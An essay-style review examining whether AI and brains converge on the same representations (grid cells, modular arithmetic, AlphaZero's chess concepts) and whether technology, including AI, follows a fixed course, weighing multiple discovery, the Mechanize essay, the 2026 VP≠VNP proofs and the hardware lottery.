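Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs, training methods and ways of reporting position. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, but few had even one grid-like unit.

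Whether grids appeared depended mostly on how the network's output represented position. No convincing grids appeared when the output was a set of coordinates, or a set of units that each responded most strongly at one place. They appeared when each unit also had a ring of inhibition around that place, with the right strength and width. This ring favours patterns with a particular spacing, so the researchers had partly built the grid into the target. The output units stood in for place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, but real place cells don't have such a ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the units more realistic variety, the networks navigated just as well without grids. Chance also affected the results. In one set of 1,086 runs, only one produced grids as good as those from the best kind of output, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting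 values did not.

The dispute continued through several rounds of rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, think that unrealistic place cells are a serious problem, but that the need for careful settings is not fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They still find broad agreement in the field about what produces grid cells. The system must perform path integration and accurately encode many positions in a form that a nonlinear decoder can read, and its neurons must limit their activity and keep their firing rates nonnegative.

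Unlike accurate coding alone, their account explains why grid cells come in groups whose patterns are shifted copies of one another. The shifted copies make it easy to update the position, because if one cell is active and the animal steps north, the same second cell should take over wherever the animal is. They are wasteful for merely recording position, because if one cell in the group can't distinguish two places, neither can the others.

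More recent networks develop grids more reliably, but the grids still depend on the design. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like units developed from every random starting point, but they disappeared when the researchers hid more of the input or changed one component. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. The evidence supports convergence on grids only under a particular combination of demands, not for navigation in general.

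The grid-cell experiments also cast doubt on a popular way of comparing networks with brains. Another team had found that navigation networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. This puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues, because such networks had few realistic grid cells. The other team had predicted each neuron's activity from a weighted combination of network units, which can fit more patterns when the units' activity is more varied. In a preliminary comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, networks with more varied activity got higher scores. Two other groups reported similar results for monkey vision and human hearing. A high score may therefore not mean that the network and the brain represent information in the same way.

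### One task, several algorithms

Even when two systems share a representation, they may use it differently. Dorrell and Whittington describe navigation networks that develop grid-like units but can track position without them. Other units, which respond in parallel bands across the floor, track position by splitting two-dimensional movement into separate one-dimensional problems. In the brain, the evidence favours a different mechanism, in which cells tuned to both place and direction shift activity from one grid cell to the next.

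Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a simpler example in 2023 in networks trained on the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. Some then added the angles, as if turning the hand by nine hours and then by five. Others used the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. This method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is near the centre and has no clear direction. The networks therefore combined several circles. Small changes in a network's design or starting values could determine which method it learned.

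The search method can also affect how a network organises what it represents. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People had bred one on a website by repeatedly choosing the variants they found interesting, and gradient descent had trained another to reproduce the picture. In the bred network, changing a single parameter could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in less meaningful ways. This is a counterexample to the idea that any successful search for the same output will find the same internal organisation, although drawing one picture is a much simpler task than modelling human language.

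### Agreement with a common cause

Agreement between two systems is much weaker evidence if they got their answers from the same source. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, use similar designs and come from researchers who read the same papers. Huh and colleagues raise this concern themselves, noting that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that successful designs also have to suit the available computer chips.

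Comparing a vision model with a language model removes only some of this shared influence. People chose what to photograph, and other people described the pictures using human categories. Koepke and colleagues say overlapping internet data would be expected to produce the broad agreement they found. Kutlu's correction can't remove this influence either, because averaging many captions cancels the peculiarities of individual writers but keeps whatever they all tend to mention.

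AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human examples, so it could not have copied human concepts from them. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, and became stronger than the best existing programs. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later examined its internal activity in chess. They could read off many concepts that human players use, such as which side has more valuable pieces and how safe a king is, and these became easier to read as training progressed.

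AlphaZero, however, began with a wide range of first moves and narrowed them down, whereas early human players mostly opened by advancing the king's pawn and only later diversified. Lisa Schut and colleagues also found patterns in AlphaZero's play that were unusual in human games. Four grandmasters who studied examples of these patterns became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose.

DeepMind's engineers designed the network and gave it a procedure for examining possible moves and replies, and McGrath's team decided which human concepts to look for. These choices influenced the result but don't explain why the concepts emerged during training. They most likely emerged because they help anyone win at chess, as the convergence claim predicts. However, chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about what separate searches would find in a world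 without them.

### Debate inside a single model

A 2026 finding might seem to extend this result to reasoning in general. Kim and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom co-wrote the study, summarise it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. The models' reasoning often resembled a debate in which different points of view were questioned, checked against one another and reconciled. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Debate-like behaviour also increased in models whose further training rewarded only correct answers.

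Evans and colleagues infer that the models rediscovered the principle that good reasoning is a social process, but "rediscovered" seems too strong. Before the reward training began, the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including arguments, interviews and court transcripts. The reward could make debate, a familiar way of writing, more common because it led to correct answers. The result is good evidence that debate helps such models reason, but not that a search without human text would produce it.

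AlphaZero does not fill this gap, because its engineers supplied the procedure it uses to consider an opponent's replies. A better test would be to reward a system for solving varied problems without first giving it human language, and then check whether separate parts of it came to propose and criticise solutions. If debate-like reasoning appeared repeatedly in systems with different designs, that would be much stronger evidence for convergence.

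### Which similarities are independent

People built all the artificial systems, so no comparison with brains is completely independent, but some comparisons depend on human examples much less than others. Edge detectors are among the best evidence of convergence, because they appear in animals and in several kinds of program that learn them from images without being given them. AlphaZero's chess concepts are also strong evidence, though only for one kind of task. Grid cells are weaker evidence, because networks develop them only under certain conditions, many of which were chosen by researchers who already knew about grid cells.

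Vision and language models may agree partly because of the structure of the world, but nobody has yet separated this from the influence of the people who took and described the pictures. Researchers could try by training vision models on recordings from unattended cameras and comparing them with models trained on other physical measurements, such as sound or touch, that people had not selected or labelled. Similarities between language models trained on much the same text add little evidence that the world's structure produces shared representations, however many models share them. Debate-like reasoning also adds little until it appears in a system that has never learned from human debates.

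## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

Human inventors raise the same problem of shared sources. If people who know nothing of one another keep making the same inventions, technology probably follows much the same course whoever happens to be alive, which would support the inevitability claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make an unusually strong version of this argument. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. In steps, it goes like this:

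1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, often from several people at once.
3. Societies without any contact develop the same basic technologies.
4. So there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and physics and economic incentives determine what people build.
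5. AI that replaces workers will be far more useful than AI that assists them, so somebody will build it.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

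The conclusion combines claims about order, date and form. The order is fixed if one invention always comes before another. The date is fixed if an invention arrives at about the same time whatever people do. The form is fixed if people always end up with the same design and use it in the same way. Barnett and colleagues already concede that dates are not fixed, since they accept that barriers can cause delays.

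### How much the dependencies settle

Some inventions need others, but many orders of invention are still possible. Suppose lenses must come before telescopes, generators before power stations, and paper before paper money. These six inventions could arrive in 720 orders without the rules and 90 with them, since each rule halves the number.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago makes a similar point about weapons. Nobody needs bigger arrows to build a bigger shield, and he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. He accepts that the internet had to come after the Industrial Revolution, but claims that people at a given level of technology can choose what to work on next. Nothing in step 1 contradicts that claim.

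Barnett and colleagues need step 2 to infer a fixed order from dependencies. If every invention appeared as soon as it became possible, inventions would appear in the order in which they became possible.

### Inventors who arrived together

Different people have sometimes arrived at the same invention at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral and passing an electric current through the solution. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design on the same day. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937.

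Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people make the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in 1922, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton, who studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber, argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of these would also have been made more than once if somebody else hadn't given up after reading that the work was done.

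The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that luck could produce much the same pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that nobody reaches for a particular apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. The chance that exactly k people reach for it is about 0.368/k!, which gives the predictions below.

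| People who made the discovery | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close except in the last row. But in the same model, only one person grabs each of another 368 apples, and nobody touches the remaining 368. So a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with many missed opportunities. If a second thousand people reached for the same thousand apples, only about 135 would still be untouched. Nearly all the apples eventually get picked, but the order depends on luck.

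Price's model may be wrong, since nobody can count the discoveries that people failed to make, and some discoveries are surely easier to reach than others. But it shows that Merton's list isn't enough to determine whether inventions come in a fixed order.

The lists have other weaknesses. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, but both could read about earlier methods of making aluminium, and both benefited from new generators that made large currents affordable. Whittle's jet engine patent was public by 1932, before von Ohain became interested in the subject. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that their theory requires shared knowledge, because it gives everyone the prerequisites. This is a good defence of step 2, but it also means that two inventors in the same scientific community are weak evidence about a history in which that community had learned different things,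 much as ravens and apes are weak evidence about planets where nerve cells never evolved.

People also compile these lists from cases they have heard of, which favors inventions made famous by disputes over who came first. An invention that was possible for centuries before anyone thought of it causes no such dispute. Even among Merton's cases, only about a fifth fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more.

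Finally, the count depends on what one calls the same invention, since a broad enough name makes almost any invention a multiple. Ogburn and Thomas listed the steamboat, with five inventors. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran one in France in 1783 but did not build a lasting business, as Robert Fulton did with the passenger service he started on the Hudson in 1807. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that such lists often put different things under one general name.

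Barnett and colleagues also apply step 2 to language models. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The two-year gap is short, but this is a single case, and NVIDIA had sold so many chips partly because companies were interested in AI.

### Aztecs and Spaniards

Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test, because their inventors couldn't read the same books. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spaniards had been out of contact for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both peoples had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

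Some of these are less independent than they look. The Spaniards hadn't invented the zero, which reached them from India through the Arab world, and their writing and most of their crops also came from further east. The fair comparison is between the Americas and the whole connected Old World, so there are only two cases, however many nations one lists. Still, people in both places independently invented farming, cities, writing and states, and this is the best evidence in the essay that such things tend to follow once people settle in large numbers.

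Writing and metalworking did not appear in the same order everywhere. In Mesopotamia, people smelted copper for more than a thousand years before anybody wrote. In Mexico and its neighbours, people wrote for roughly a thousand years before they worked metal. The Incas had fine metalwork and a large bureaucracy, but they kept their accounts on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. Neither technology depends on the other, so either can come first.

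Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no oxen or horses. He answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull carts, but used them only to carry loads.

His point about llamas is fairly weak. Llamas lived thousands of kilometres from the Aztecs, and Inca roads climbed mountains by stairways, where a pack animal is more useful than a cart. His point about the wheelbarrow is better, because the Old World was also slow to adopt it. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they had wheelbarrows, and labourers in China were using wheelbarrows about a thousand years before Europeans did.

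Barnett and colleagues could say that they expect the same technology only where people face similar problems with similar resources, and that the wheel solves fewer problems without draught animals. That is reasonable, but it makes the order of inventions depend on which animals happen to live nearby.

Drago also describes a Greek device from the second century BC that used gears to track the heavens. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The prerequisites must have existed for somebody to build it, so the long gap is a clear exception to the rule that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. Roman builders made a remarkably durable concrete, and later builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years.

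Drago calls the belief in a fixed course unfalsifiable when its defenders answer that the gears came back eventually and that Mexico City is now full of cars. He adds that Mexico's cars show only that the technology spread there, not that it was invented a second time. He is right that the belief is unfalsifiable if it has no deadline, but a claim such as "complex gearing spreads within 500 years of its invention" can be tested, and it is false.

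### Fourteen features of neural networks

AI research has a short history, but almost all of it is in print. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looked for repeated inventions in it. Most of the study compares the effects of mutations with those of 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a network. It also lists 14 design features that, by Spiro's count, were each invented three to five times by different research groups working on different applications.

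Attention, normalisation and gating are among the features invented five times. Attention lets a network weigh how relevant each part of its input is to the others. Normalisation rescales the activity inside the network to keep it in a steady range, and gating controls how much of a signal passes through. Spiro then applied a stricter rule, counting two inventions as separate only if they shared no authors and came from different fields of application. Each of the three features still had four origins. For attention, the fields were language, images, video, and systems that combine several kinds of data.

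The stricter rule doesn't solve the main problem, which is that AI researchers read one another's papers. In 2018, for example, Xiaolong Wang and colleagues introduced a network for video in a paper that shared no authors with the one on the Transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. But they cited the Transformer and described its form of attention as a special case of their own method. A rule based on authors and fields would count the two as separate origins. Spiro acknowledges the problem and treats the counts as upper limits.

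Spiro also gives no procedure for choosing the 14 features and no count of the features that only one group invented, so we can't use the list to estimate how often AI researchers repeat an invention.

Spiro calculates that convergence, adjusted for the number of lineages, is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of the difference comes from dividing by roughly 20 major research groups in AI and by millions of species in biology. If 20 groups invent something four times, the rate is 0.2 per group, which is about 57,000 times the rate for two million species that evolve camera eyes seven times (0.0000035 per species).

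A better study would choose its features by a fixed rule, include those that appeared only once, and check whether each later paper cites an earlier one. Citations would still miss ideas that spread through conversation or when a researcher changes jobs.

### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026 two AI companies released proofs of the same famous conjecture within hours of each other. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. More precisely, he conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications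 needed to compute it eventually exceeds every polynomial in the number of rows.

Both proofs show that he was right. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of steps in each:

Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". Anthropic's limit is higher for large tables because 4/3 is more than 5/4. OpenAI's paper also covers methods that approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy.

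OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs that VP ≠ VNP look like a perfect multiple discovery, though the timing is less clear. In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news item, miho (2026) calls the two proofs independent. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report, OpenAI posted its paper 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, with 440,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. OpenAI probably didn't produce all of that after seeing Anthropic's paper. It says it had the result on 6 November, though it has offered no evidence. If it did, the two companies may have made the discovery weeks apart, and OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic had just published.

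The companies also drew on common sources. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, including a manuscript by OpenAI. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a weaker limit on writing permanents as determinants among the many results OpenAI had released in October. Whether that result helped either proof is unknown.

Opinions differ on how similar the two arguments are. To Aaronson, a complexity theorist, the techniques seemed similar on a first look, since both compress the problem and finish with diagonalisation, a method more than a century old. 新智元 describes two different routes. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps, which would explain both impressions.

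An earlier case shows how easy it is to overcount independent discoveries. In October OpenAI announced that the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Anthropic then released its own paper, and two mathematicians posted simpler proofs. That makes four proofs, but at least the last two were follow-ups to a published result.

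AI companies may also learn from unpublished work in a way that Merton never had to consider. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a concern of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. His team had put its drafts on a famous problem about fluids into OpenAI's coding assistant, and he worried that OpenAI might have trained on them before its own model solved a version of the problem. If a company did this, two proofs could share a source even if no one had read anyone else's paper.

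The VP ≠ VNP proofs are still good evidence that neither company was essential. If Anthropic hadn't existed in November 2026, the world would probably have had a proof within hours, or at most within months. But by then two rich companies already had very similar machines, so the proofs are weak evidence about what would happen if history restarted from 1979.

They also make step 2 look doubtful. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof combines diagonalisation with a variant of a 1980s theory by Volker Strassen. If the main ingredients were available for decades, the proof did not follow quickly. AI could be called the missing prerequisite, but if whatever was missing always counts as a prerequisite, nothing could show that an invention came late.

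The proof also came by an unexpected route. For about 25 years, a research programme called geometric complexity theory had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced geometry, but neither proof uses it. Someone listing the proof's prerequisites in 2020 might well have included that programme. Once an invention exists, people can easily assume that the steps that led to it were the only ones possible.

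### The same end by different routes

Mathematics is also the field most likely to follow a fixed course, because a conjecture like Valiant's has only one correct answer. The two companies could differ in their methods and limits, but they couldn't both have been right if they had reached opposite conclusions. A technology can vary more because it has to suit users, laws and prices as well as physics.

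*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that societies often head somewhere predictable but argues that the route still matters. The British Empire was going to lose its larger colonies sooner or later, but the United States fought a war to leave, Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, and in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. In response to the image of the stream, the writer points out that plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, some of it frozen for more than a million years, and that the Amish still live without much of modern technology.

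Drago calls the Mechanize view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He argues that people who really thought automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This isn't a strong objection, because one can believe that something will happen anyway and still want it sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation. But that aim commits them to the view that a few people's work can change when it happens.

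They most want to show that AI will take a form that replaces workers instead of assisting them. Telephones and Aztec cities have little to do with that claim, and their main argument for it is economic. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago replies that people threatened with replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive, so there will be a large market for AI that assists. His reply holds as long as a person with a tool does some part of the job better or more cheaply than a machine alone. If the machine eventually does every part better for less money, few workers could afford a tool good enough to save their jobs.

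The telephone's later history fits both sides fairly well. The first commercial exchange that connected calls automatically opened in Indiana in 1892, and machines eventually replaced the operators who connected local calls by hand. But the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978, 86 years later.

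## How human choices shaped present AI

Most scholars who study technology think that society shapes it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts their view with that of politicians and computer scientists, who usually talk about AI as an outside force acting on people. In its strongest form, the scholars' view is that several designs would have worked, that people with particular interests settled on one, and that their choice became hard to reverse and gave some people power over others. The classic evidence comes from much older technologies.

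### Bicycles, reactors and tomato harvesters

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the social construction of technology in 1984. In their theory, an invention means different things to different groups, and its design settles only when the groups that matter consider their problems solved. Their main example was the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn, about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. Young men enjoyed the speed and the danger, but women in long skirts and many older men rejected it. Makers tried many other designs before a low bicycle with a chain and air-filled tyres satisfied almost everyone in the 1890s. John Dunlop had made the tyres to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until people began winning races on them.

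The low bicycle would probably have become standard anyway, because a chain lets a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, which made the dangerous big wheel unnecessary. The recumbent, on which the rider leans back, is a better example of contingency. Francis Faure broke the record for distance ridden in an hour on one in 1933, and the next year cycling's governing body excluded recumbents from its competitions. That decision partly explains why racing bicycles look the way they do, though the fastest pedal-powered vehicles are still recumbents with streamlined shells.

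Path dependence is the persistence of an early choice because later investment makes switching costly. The economist Brian Arthur analysed it in 1989 with a model that works roughly like this. Half of all buyers get 10 units of benefit from technology A and 5 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 unit to its value, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. Buyers arrive in random order. Once A is six buyers ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and B never sells again. The same happens in reverse if B gets six ahead. One of them reaches that lead after 36 buyers on average. Which one does is a matter of chance, and nobody finds out whether the other would have been better after a million sales.

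Arthur's real examples included nuclear power. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, American companies used that experience to build power stations, and most of the world's power reactors are now of this kind. The alternatives also worked: Canada used heavy water and Britain used gas, and their reactors supplied electricity for decades. But Britain switched to ordinary water for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Ordinary water may have been the better design all along, or everyone else's experience with it may have made it cheaper to build.

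Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that designs can embody political arrangements. His most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers, is his weakest. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways banned buses anyway. Winner's tomato harvester is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Some would have quit without the machine, since farms were getting larger anyway and a program that supplied Mexican workers ended in 1964, but it is harder to believe that 85 percent would have quit in a decade.

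AI has a close equivalent in the choice between keeping a model's weights private and publishing them. If a chatbot runs only on its maker's computers, the maker can monitor it, change it overnight or withdraw it. Publishing the weights passes much of that power to anyone who downloads them. Gradient descent works the same way in both cases, and companies now release models of both kinds, so we can observe the alternative instead of imagining it. The cost of training is less a matter of choice. As long as the best models require enormous numbers of expensive chips, rich organisations will have an advantage under any licence.

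### Chips made for games

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

Millions of people bought graphics processors (GPUs) to play video games. Drawing a game's scenes and running a neural network both involve doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. In 2007 NVIDIA released software that made its GPUs easier to program for other purposes, and two years later Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor could. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. In a contest to name the objects in photographs,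 AlexNet's five best guesses were all wrong for 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers.

The main ideas behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s or earlier. Hooker argues that they had looked like failures for so long because the hardware didn't suit them.

Deep learning did not strictly need the graphics chips (GPUs) made for gaming, but without them it needed a budget like Google's. Computer Architecture Today compares training with and without them. In the same year as AlexNet, Google was training large networks on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores with a system called DistBelief. One network used 16,000 cores and learned to detect cats in stills from online videos. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of about that size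 on three machines with GPUs, though Hooker gives the equipment as two processor cores and four GPUs.

Purpose-built chips might not have filled the gap quickly. Intel and others sold chips for neural networks around 1990 but found few customers, partly because ordinary processors kept getting faster. Gamers funded the development of a chip that AI researchers could not have funded. Without games, deep learning would probably have taken off some years later, and at a large company instead of a university. This inference rests on a few cases, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

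*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) objects that the winning methods weren't arbitrary. It claims, in deliberately overstated form, that brains and neural networks apply the same principles of learning to different materials. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so it saves energy with sparse connections and slow signals. A GPU can draw 700 watts or more and is best at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, so its networks rely on brute force. If so, a different chip would have led to a different-looking machine with similar abilities. That is plausible, and it would limit the lottery to the form of AI. But the existence of brains doesn't tell us how soon engineers would have found another way to build those abilities.

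Hooker also worries about the future, because chips have become more specialised, which makes unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks are one example. Hinton and colleagues proposed them in 2017, and they ran badly on existing chips, though nobody knows whether they would have been any good. Text diffusion, a method that starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once, is a more doubtful example. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for Transformers could hold it back, but Google demonstrated a fast text-diffusion model that same year.

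*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues instead that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which creates a market for them. Companies also replace AI chips every few years, whereas a reactor runs for decades. Both facts make this lock-in easier to escape than the kind Arthur described, although software and engineers' habits outlast the chips.

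### Research programmes that lost their funding

Funding decisions are the other commonly proposed turning point. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network, with funding from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Networks with more layers can, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them. Most of the money went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a machine to reason with.

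More money for neural networks in the 1970s would probably have made little difference. OpenAI later estimated that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, could do at most 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century. The 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train AlexNet didn't exist either. By the 2000s computers were fast enough for money to matter, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported Hinton's group when few others were interested. But a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber was also winning image contests with networks on GPUs in 2011. If Hinton's group in Toronto had lost its funding, the breakthrough might have come from Switzerland at about the same time.

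Symbolic AI once had both substantial funding and specialized hardware. In the 1980s companies sold computers designed to run LISP, the field's most popular programming language, and Japan spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on machines built around another, Prolog. The LISP machines lost their market when ordinary workstations caught up, and the Japanese project never produced the intelligent computers its planners had hoped for. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. His team entered millions of statements over the following decades without producing a generally intelligent machine. These failures are fairly good evidence that symbolic AI lost because of its own limitations, but weaker evidence about what it might have done with the funding that neural networks receive now. Symbolic AI also didn't disappear, since the proof checkers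 that mathematicians now use on AI's theorems are descended from it.

The evidence suggests that the more recent decisions Drago points to brought general AI years closer, rather than decades as he thinks. These decisions were Google's publication of the Transformer in 2017, the founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit, and the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed. Researchers had already described attention in 2014, and a month before Google's paper, researchers at Facebook published another translation network that processed a whole sentence in parallel. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had had LaMDA for more than a year, and Anthropic had trained an assistant but chosen not to release it. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot by 2024.

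A belief that AI was inevitable helped to create OpenAI, one of the companies that made AI arrive sooner. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Technology and Society describes a similar case. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter helped to start the American project to build one, although Germany never made a sustained effort of its own.

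### Machines made from human records

AI's character depends much more on what it learns from than on hardware and funding, which mostly affect when it arrives and who builds it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, rather than intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from person to person, as writing and printing did. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, coordinates people by condensing what they know. A price condenses the knowledge and wishes of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, and a language model condenses a vast amount of writing into its parameters.

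On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. AlexNet also depended on about 49,000 workers, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who helped sort the photographs it learned from.

The dependence of AI models on human writing is the best argument that the character of present AI is contingent. A civilisation with the same physics and chips, but different books and different arguments on its internet, would get a model with different habits. If it had kept its writing on paper, it would get a model later or not at all. Farrell and colleagues stress that nearly all information became digital around 2000, which made it possible to collect.

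Farrell and colleagues go further and say that larger models of the same design won't become agents, because such models only sample text and have no conception of truth. Later developments have weakened that claim. Companies now also train models by rewarding results that a computer can check, and some of those models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A summary of human writing can't contain a proof that isn't in the writing. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a market also produces prices nobody knew in advance, and they do say that models reorganise information in novel ways. Still, a system that works on a problem for hours and tests its own attempts has little in common with a library catalogue. Their account explains where models got their abilities much better than it identifies the limits of those abilities.

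Matteo Pasquinelli traces AI further back, to human work rather than text. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he argues that AI grew more out of the automation of organised labour than out of attempts to copy the brain. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and several dozen people did the rest, which required only adding and subtracting. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences grow by 2 each time, so anyone who can add can continue the list. Charles Babbage then designed a machine to replace the people doing the adding. In Pasquinelli's view, the machine imitated a division of labour that already existed, and he sees Rosenblatt's perceptron as a later step that automated the work of recognising patterns.

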